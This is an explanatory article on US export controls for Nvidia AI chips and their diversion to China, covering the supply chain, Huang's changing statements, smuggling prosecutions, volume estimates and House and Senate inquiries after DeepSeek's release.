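# Nvidia and responsibility for AI chips diverted to China

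## US export controls and how a chip travels from Nvidia to its user

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the processors that companies around the world use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China, and it normally refuses one for the newest generation. Chinese users have still obtained such chips through intermediaries in other countries. The number of chips diverted this way is disputed, as is how much Nvidia knew. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro 2026) quotes two statements by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. Prosecutors have won some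 guilty pleas from people in the trade, but many of their allegations have yet to reach trial, and inquiries in Congress continue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them between parties within a foreign country. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Officials may weigh each application on its merits ("case-by-case review") or start from a refusal ("presumption of denial"), which in practice works as a ban.

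### The chip rules since October 2022

BIS mostly controls chips by performance rather than by name, so Nvidia has been able to design chips for China that fall just under the limits. BIS has more than once changed the limits afterwards.

- October 2022: the first rule caught the A100, then Nvidia's standard data-centre chip, and its successor, the H100. A chip fell under the rule if it combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.
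- October 2023: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the test of link speed disappeared, and the A800 and H800 came under control. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, a chip with far less computing power but fast memory.
- April 2025: the Trump administration halted H20 sales as well. It cleared them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
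- January 2026: BIS opened the way for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, which President Trump had said the month before that he would allow.
- November 2026: BIS extended the licence requirement to five countries outside China, and to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below two ceilings from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The ceilings are a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H200 is below both ceilings, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 and a processing performance of about 15,800. A B200, from the later Blackwell generation,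 exceeds both, at about 8,000 and 36,000. The rule does not mention Blackwell, but chips above the ceilings still face a presumption of denial, so Blackwell chips remain barred from China.

The conditions are strict even for the H200. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. It must also list any remote users in China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The softer policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must be shipped there first to qualify for export to China.

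Sales under this policy came late and did not last. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the first deliveries reached ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, under import licences that China grants case by case. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. This seems to conflict with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

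Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that by 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips from the Hopper generation (the family that includes the H100 and H200) to China, according to Colette Kress, then interim chief executive. She told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the third quarter. Both that article and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) report that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. Six days later, Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated Huang as chief executive. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200 in China but did not expect to sell it there.

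Under its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". BIS justifies the controls by the danger that advanced AI models could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires.) Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. In Malaysia, for example, an exporter needs a licence to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre but not one owned by an American cloud company.

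The rule sets a threshold for rented computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

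The rule took effect on 19 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### From Nvidia's design to the end user

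A Blackwell chip that ends up in a data centre in Malaysia starts as a design by Nvidia, which has no factory. Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which makes the chip and packages it with memory from other suppliers. Nvidia pays TSMC as a contractor, and the chip is Nvidia's to sell. At this stage Nvidia has all the important information, including how many working chips exist.

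US law applies to the chip even if it never enters the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The November rule keeps that claim worldwide for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out.

Nvidia usually sells the chip next, most often to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell. The server maker mounts the chip, often with seven others, in a computer with ordinary processors, storage, power supply and cooling. Nvidia has a contract with this buyer and knows its invoice and delivery addresses, which may be in different countries. Caro cites Nvidia's filings, which show that in the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent.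 Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the goods were "almost always shipped elsewhere". This is common practice among multinational companies. The gap does not show that any of those chips went to China, but it does show that an invoice is poor evidence of where a chip is.

The server maker sells the computer to a distributor, which resells it, or directly to a cloud company or another business. Nvidia is not a party to these sales. It still knows the largest cloud companies, because they plan their purchases with it years ahead. But most of what Nvidia knows about a small firm that buys forty servers from a regional distributor comes from the server maker or the distributor. Nvidia calls such buyers "indirect customers" in its annual reports and estimates their share of revenue from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales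 data. In the latest report, it acknowledges that "the end customer and shipping location may be different", a line that Caro quotes.

The last party in the chain is the end user, the organisation that operates the chips. It may not be the buyer. For instance, a finance company can buy servers and lease them to an operator, or a parent company can buy them for a subsidiary. A cloud company that runs its own servers is also an end user, but it rents out the computing power to customers who sign no contract with Nvidia, receive no hardware, and may be in any country with an internet connection.

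| Step | Who sells to whom | What Nvidia sees |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC makes the chip for Nvidia | Quantities and condition of the chips |
| First sale | Nvidia to a server maker | Buyer, invoice address, delivery address |
| Onward sale | Server maker to a distributor or cloud company | Large buyers directly; small ones mainly through the seller |
| Use | Operator to tenants, if it rents the chips out | Little, unless the operator shares it |

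Each company in the chain has its own duties. The October 2022 rule covered chips and, according to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, computers that contain them, so a server maker or distributor needs a licence for a controlled destination just as Nvidia would. When a server leaves Malaysia for China, the company that sends it may be three or four sales removed from Nvidia. Huang told the Senate that the supply chain is "complicated and vast" and that it has "sources of leakages". Caro, a commentator, is harsher and argues that Nvidia built a business that never had to ask where its chips went. The filings he cites support only part of that judgement. They show that the places where chips are billed, shipped and used can differ, but they do not show what Nvidia asked its buyers.

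### Diversion, smuggling, legal resale and remote access

A controlled product is diverted when it goes to a user, use or country other than the one declared or permitted. Smuggling is diversion in which someone illegally moves the physical product, usually with false paperwork. Legal resale is an onward sale that needs no licence or for which the seller has one. Remote access means using chips over a network from another country. In everyday argument, people often call any diversion or remote access "smuggling", which makes it hard to tell what they are alleging.

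EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) includes two cases that show the difference between diversion and smuggling. In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors describe shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and neither destination required a licence at the time. If the goods were really bound for China, as the prosecutors allege, this was diversion from the start, and it became smuggling once somebody carried them across the Chinese border. The Houston case shows signs of smuggling much earlier. Prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were removed from the equipment at a warehouse in the United States and replaced with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist.

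The H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 were legally exported, under a US export licence and a Chinese import licence. If a server maker or distributor handled them on the way under the same permissions, its sale was legal resale. A photograph of an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre therefore doesn't show by itself that the chip was diverted illegally. That depends on the model, the date and whether anyone held a licence.

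The fourth case is remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that may not buy an advanced Nvidia chip rents time on one abroad. This is not smuggling, because no hardware moves, and it is not diversion if the data centre told its supplier the truth about its customers and the rules allowed the service. Whether the rules allowed it before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster call the new rule's statements about earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable". The position has been clearer since 19 November. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and later turns them over to a Chinese company needs a licence once it passes the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export.

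Some of these controls apply regardless of what the seller knows or suspects. A server bound for a Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence even if the seller suspects nothing. The control on remote access, however, applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of the sale. In US export law, knowledge means awareness of a fact or of a high probability that it is true. The authorities can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

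BIS guidance ties this test to red flags, which are facts about a transaction that should make a seller ask questions before going ahead. Its examples include a buyer who turns down routine installation, a freight company named as the final destination, and a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business. In a Tampa case that illustrates the last example, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer for processors bound for China and had never completed a property deal. A seller that notices a red flag may still go ahead if it gets satisfactory answers to its questions, but it cannot use ignorance as a defence if it chose not to ask.

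## Nvidia's claim of no diversion and the evidence on it

Nvidia has made several claims about diversion that sound alike, but it would take different facts to disprove each one:

- No diversion happens.
- Nvidia has found no diversion.
- Nvidia has never sold to a buyer it believed was diverting.
- Diversion happens, but it is small, or the diverted systems are of little use without Nvidia's support.

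One proven case of diversion is enough to refute the claim that none happens, but it doesn't show that Nvidia has found any, because a company can search poorly and find nothing. Only internal records and testimony can show what Nvidia's staff knew about a buyer at the time of a sale, and therefore what the company believed. The scale of diversion and whether smuggled servers work are separate questions, which don't depend on what anyone at Nvidia believed.

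### Nvidia's statements from May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025, Huang responded to reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China by saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Caro quotes the two reasons he gave. The first was that a Grace Blackwell system, a computer the size of a large cabinet, "is nearly two tonnes", so nobody could hide one in a bag. The second was that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". These reasons, if sound, would show that diversion hardly happens, which is a stronger claim than that there is no evidence of it.

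Neither reason is strong. Freight companies move two-tonne loads every day, and Nvidia's chips also come in much smaller servers and on boards of eight. Relying on buyers to monitor themselves doesn't work when the buyer is a smuggler.

By July 2025 Nvidia was making a different argument. After the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, the company replied that building data centres out of smuggled products made no sense, technically or economically, because it services and supports only authorised ones. It said much the same in November, after arrests in Florida. This view is compatible with believing that no smuggling takes place, but as a reply to a report of smuggling it amounts only to a claim that buying smuggled chips is a mistake.

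In December 2025, Nvidia responded to a news report claiming that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had obtained Blackwell chips from data centres that intermediaries set up abroad and then dismantled. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the claim and had received no tips. It called such smuggling far-fetched but promised to follow up any tip it received.

A year later, Huang gave up the broadest claim. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He still maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them.

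Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's change of position does not settle whether she is right, because he would have needed a new answer by December 2026 whether he had been mistaken or lying in May 2025.

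### Guilty pleas and allegations

The clearest evidence that diversion happens is a Texas smuggling case. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the results of the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

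Hsu's plea is enough to show that chips had already been diverted when Huang came close to saying that none had been.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation. Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company based in Beijing. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who gave false information about the customers. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention that goods were bound for China, and discussed a false story to get back equipment the authorities had detained. Hsu's plea does not prove these allegations. Both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings when the department announced the charges.

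The Florida case is much smaller. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors accuse four people of sending 400 A100s to China through other Asian countries between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a further export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and another of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China and never applied for a licence. They face charges of breaking export-control law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

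The largest case by far is in New York. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The prosecutors referred to the company that built the servers only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", and described Liaw as a co-founder and board member and Chang as a manager in its Taiwan office. Fortune (2026) identified the company as Supermicro, which replied that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive, Charles Liang.

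Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports often mistake for the value of the diverted goods. The March announcement gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. If that is right, one of the biggest known flows of Nvidia chips to China was at its height around the time Huang said there was no evidence of diversion.

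Sun has since pleaded guilty, according to the court docket for 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the plea covers four counts, one more than in March, because Sun also admitted conspiring to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. That makes him a potential witness against Liaw, who is due in court on 3 May 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his denial. After Sun's plea it is hard to argue that there was no scheme, but the plea does not prove that Liaw took part. A jury could still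 reject the prosecutors' account of his role or their figures.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies as a front to place orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao and Chang are fugitives, so Liaw may be the only one of the three to stand trial.

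Federal agents arrested Greg Lui in California on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department accuses him of using false papers and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth to the Chinese government. Lui owned a computer supplier called EarthMade. The indictment, as reported in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), alleges that EarthMade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. BIS treats it as a red flag when a freight company is named as the final destination, and a freight company paying for the servers seems at least as odd.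 However, EarthMade's suppliers may not have seen who was paying EarthMade.

In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China, EconoTimes reports. The B300 is an upgraded chip from the Blackwell generation, which the United States still bars from China altogether. Most of the American cases involve the older Hopper chips or the still older A100, although Freifeld reports that the New York indictment also mentions the B200.

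Not all of these allegations will hold up. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five federal cases, with several guilty pleas and judgments but also one decision excluding key evidence.

### What Nvidia had found

The prosecutions do not show that Nvidia had found diversion by May 2025. Hsu had not yet pleaded guilty, and Liaw was not indicted until ten months later. The defendants in New York allegedly used encrypted messages and false records to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff as well as the government. Nvidia was one step further from the buyer than the manufacturer was, so it could easily have known less.

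Still, "no evidence" was too strong. Huang was responding to press reports of diversion, and a press report is evidence, though weaker than a conviction. He could have said that Nvidia had investigated the reports and been unable to confirm them, although people would then have asked how thoroughly it had investigated.

In the New York case, the manufacturer's compliance team audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025 and, according to EconoTimes, recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say that the buyer had thousands of these replicas, and that Sun and a broker later changed the labels and serial numbers on some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. One of the auditors was allegedly away during the August count and staying with a buyer in the region.

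If auditors would report a full warehouse whether it held real servers or replicas, their report is very weak evidence that the servers are there. A company that finds its buyers' paperwork in order and concludes that it has no evidence of diversion has also learned little, because in most of these cases the smugglers prepared the paperwork carefully. Dummy servers would have been much less likely to pass an audit that switched on a random sample of machines.

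Hsu's guilty plea has been public since December 2025, so Nvidia can no longer say that no evidence of diversion exists. It could still say that its own staff have never found a case, but Huang doesn't say in his written testimony whether they have. He writes that Nvidia has teams looking at Megaspeed, and that it has developed Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia's claim that it has found nothing may therefore have been true in 2025, and may even be true now, but it was always weak evidence that no chips were being diverted.

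### What Nvidia believed about its buyers

Huang's remaining claim is carefully worded. He testified only that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or was going to. He may well be sincere, but Nvidia has many thousands of employees, and he could be wrong about what a regional sales team suspected.

The word "customer" also narrows the claim, because Nvidia's customer is usually a server maker. In the New York case, the alleged diverter bought from the American manufacturer. In the Texas case, a large order went to Lenovo, the Chinese computer company, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s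 in total. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards.

If Nvidia sold those chips to Lenovo, Huang's claim holds for that sale almost regardless of what Hsu did next, because Lenovo was the customer and sells servers worldwide for ordinary purposes. The order does not show what Lenovo knew about Hsu's plans, or whether anyone at Nvidia had heard of him.

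Then there is "believed", which is narrower than the legal test of knowledge, since that test also catches a seller who deliberately fails to ask. Suppose a sales manager thinks that a buyer is probably a front, decides not to look into it and so never quite comes to believe it. Huang's sentence could be true of that sale, yet Nvidia might still have broken the law. His testimony is a denial of conscious complicity, which is the most serious accusation against the company, but it falls short of a claim that Nvidia always met its legal duties. (Elsewhere in the statement he says that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully", which describes the duty rather than the record.)

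The evidence so far is consistent with Huang's claim. Nvidia is not a defendant in any of the prosecutions described here, and in the New York case prosecutors describe the server maker's compliance team as a target of the deception, even though one of the accused sat on the server maker's board. This gives the claim some support, since investigators have had access to messages between the people who moved the servers, but the support is weaker because the investigations are not over. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that President Trump, in a post during the hearing, called for the federal investigation into Nvidia to be "strong, tough, and concise". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the company preserve its documents.

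The claim is most open to challenge in the case of Megaspeed, itself an Nvidia customer. Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and five days later prosecutors alleged that the defendants in New York had diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. The claim still stands, mainly because nobody has made public an example of Nvidia completing a sale while believing that the buyer was diverting chips. It is also the hardest of Nvidia's claims for outsiders to disprove.

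### The size of the trade

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled to China. The prosecutions give a minimum number, and higher estimates depend on how far they extrapolate from the deals that journalists and researchers happened to learn about.

The best-known estimate is from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In June 2025 its researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked largely from public reports of smuggling, and the median is closer to a rough guess than a measurement.

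The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that spring. Its reporters took a narrower approach, relying on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. These sources are better evidence that particular deals took place, but contracts can fall through, and the reporters could only add up the deals they found.

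Prices from the court cases make these figures comparable. Hsu's order with Lenovo came to about $23,000 a chip on bare boards. According to Kovar, Lui allegedly ordered 27 complete servers for about $7.6 million, or some $281,000 each. If each held the usual eight chips, that is about $35,000 a chip, including the rest of the computer. The conversions below use the board price for Hsu's case and the server price for the others.

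| Source of the figure | Period | Value | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's guilty plea (exports and attempts) | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | 7,000 |
| Charges against Lui | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | 8,500 |
| Charges against Liaw and others | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | 14,500 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 28,000 |
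| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | $3 billion to $5 billion at the median | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

The numbers for 2025 are probably too high, since newer servers cost more than the ones Lui allegedly bought. The three weeks in the New York case also seem to fall within the period that the Financial Times studied, so adding the two figures could count the same servers twice. But if prosecutors are right, a single scheme moved half the newspaper's $1 billion total in about a quarter of the time, which makes that total look more like a minimum than an exaggeration.

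The three court figures total just under $1 billion over roughly two and a half years, while the think tank's median for 2024 alone is several times higher. Most of the estimated trade is therefore inferred. The median could still be right, because police usually catch only part of an illegal trade, and nobody knows what part. An estimate near the bottom of the range has become hard to defend, because the Texas and California cases alone cover more than 15,000 chips, many of them apparently bought or shipped in 2024.

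Press investigations in the autumn of 2026 pointed to a larger trade. In September, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered a report that Chinese firms were getting round the restrictions on that scale. In November, CBS News looked at American companies with Chinese owners. Some of these companies had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (ANI, 2026). These deals were not necessarily diversion. A lease to a Malaysian company, for example, may have been legal at the time, and the chips may still be in Malaysia. Adding such chips to the number smuggled would give a larger total, but it would no longer be a count of smuggled chips.

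The smuggling is small relative to Nvidia's revenue, though not necessarily by other measures. Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that covers most of 2024 was about $130 billion, so even $5 billion worth of smuggled servers would be less than 4 percent of it. Losing all of that trade would barely affect Nvidia's finances, which weakens the suspicion that it needed smugglers' money.

The same quantities are large for a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the slowed-down H800s. Hsu's order with Lenovo was for 2,400 chips that were at least as capable. The servers that allegedly left for China in three weeks of 2025 would have held several times as many. Diversion is therefore small relative to Nvidia's finances, but not when judged against the purpose of the export controls, which is to limit what Chinese developers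 and the Chinese military can do.

### Whether smuggled systems work

Nvidia argues that smuggled data centres are a poor investment, partly because they are hard to maintain. Large AI systems do break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An authorised customer can get replacement parts and engineers from the manufacturer, but the owner of a smuggled server has no warranty and has often paid the smugglers a premium.

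But a buyer can manage without much of that support. CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips, is free, as Caro notes. Nvidia's repair service is harder to replace, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips and that demand was booming. A buyer can also order spare servers and take parts from broken ones, which is wasteful but may be acceptable to a developer that cannot buy the chips legally.

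The buyers' behaviour is perhaps the best evidence that the machines worked. If prosecutors are right, customers in China kept ordering through the same Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025, in growing quantities. Some may have been dealers who never ran the servers themselves, but a market in machines that did not work would not have lasted that long. In the Florida case, someone allegedly thought it worthwhile to smuggle 400 A100s, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2020.

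Caro's account of Nvidia's business suggests why. A laboratory that has written its programs for Nvidia's software cannot easily switch, even to cheaper chips from another company. Without a smuggled server, its realistic options may be to use a slower legal chip, spend months rewriting its programs or rent computing power abroad. Renting is the strongest point in Nvidia's favour, since a data centre in Malaysia can offer the same chips with full support. Some customers allegedly paid smugglers anyway, which suggests that they wanted physical control of the hardware. A customer with military ties, like those prosecutors describe in New York, would have an obvious reason to keep its work off a foreign company's computers and would probably care less about the cost.

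Nvidia can refuse to support a smuggled server only if it can recognise the server as smuggled, and someone who has forged export papers can presumably forge a service request. The lack of official service makes smuggled systems more expensive and less reliable, which may deter some buyers, but the systems remain usable. Nvidia has published no failure rates or other data showing how much worse they perform.

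## The congressional inquiries after DeepSeek's release

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, released R1, a free model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek's models rivalled some of the best American ones with far less computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that US technology shares lost about $1 trillion.

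DeepSeek's own figures raised questions about the chips it had used. It had built R1 on V3, the model it released a month earlier, and V3's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours for training. That is about 57 days of continuous running on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek disclosed, and it would cost less than $6 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude all the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek may have become that efficient, in which case the export controls were holding Chinese developers back less than supporters of the controls had hoped. It may instead have had many more chips than it disclosed, including some it could not legally buy.

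The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party suspected from the start that DeepSeek had hidden chips. Within days of the release, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called for tighter controls on shipments through third countries. They pointed out that Singapore had accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, although most of the goods went to users elsewhere. They wrote that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing unless they were willing to crack down on shipments to China.

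### The April 2025 report and the letter to Nvidia

The committee published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025. Much of it concerns accusations unrelated to chips, such as that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored answers and copied American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), is fairly cautious about chips. It says DeepSeek "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting round the controls. Under the heading "Corporate Complicity", the committee also accused Huang of directing Nvidia to design a modified chip to exploit loopholes in the October 2023 rule.

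Nine days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP was less cautious. Its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), said the same report revealed that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors. The press release is closer to the evidence, because the figure of 60,000 is an estimate by the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, not a count from shipping records.

Among the report's recommendations, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), were incentives for industry insiders to report violations of export controls. The committee also wrote to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* lists the records it demanded:

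- every customer in China or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that had bought more than 499 AI chips since the start of 2020, with the types, quantities, dates, end user and stated final destination
- all communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek or related entities
- all contracts with Chinese organisations under US trade or security restrictions

Claims Journal (2025) reported that the first demand covered 11 countries and that Nvidia had until 30 April to respond. Such a list would be a good test of what Nvidia knew about its large direct buyers, but a poorer one further down the chain. A firm with forty servers of eight chips each would not appear, because it has only 320 chips, and a smuggler could use several front companies and keep each below the limit. The "stated final destination" is also the item a dishonest buyer is most likely to have falsified.

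Nvidia responded publicly that it follows "the government's directions to the letter". It said that the industry exports to well-known companies and that the government would say so if it objected. Nvidia also said that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the goods went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". Nvidia was defending its own sales and did not address whether DeepSeek had restricted chips.

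The following January, Moolenaar quoted from documents that Nvidia had handed over. He quoted only records about DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether the committee ever received the customer list. By June 2026, Congress had turned to Nvidia's own checks. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the criminal cases raise "serious questions about NVIDIA's compliance practices".

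### Chips that DeepSeek could buy lawfully

Tom's Hardware gives SemiAnalysis's estimate by model, which makes it possible to check how many of the 60,000 chips needed a smuggler at all.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

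Five-sixths of the chips could therefore have reached DeepSeek legally. CyberScoop reports that High-Flyer, the trading firm run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave DeepSeek access to a computing system with 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer built that system in 2021, before the first controls. Some of the H800s and H20s could still have been smuggled or have arrived after the dates in the table, but the total can be explained without assuming so.

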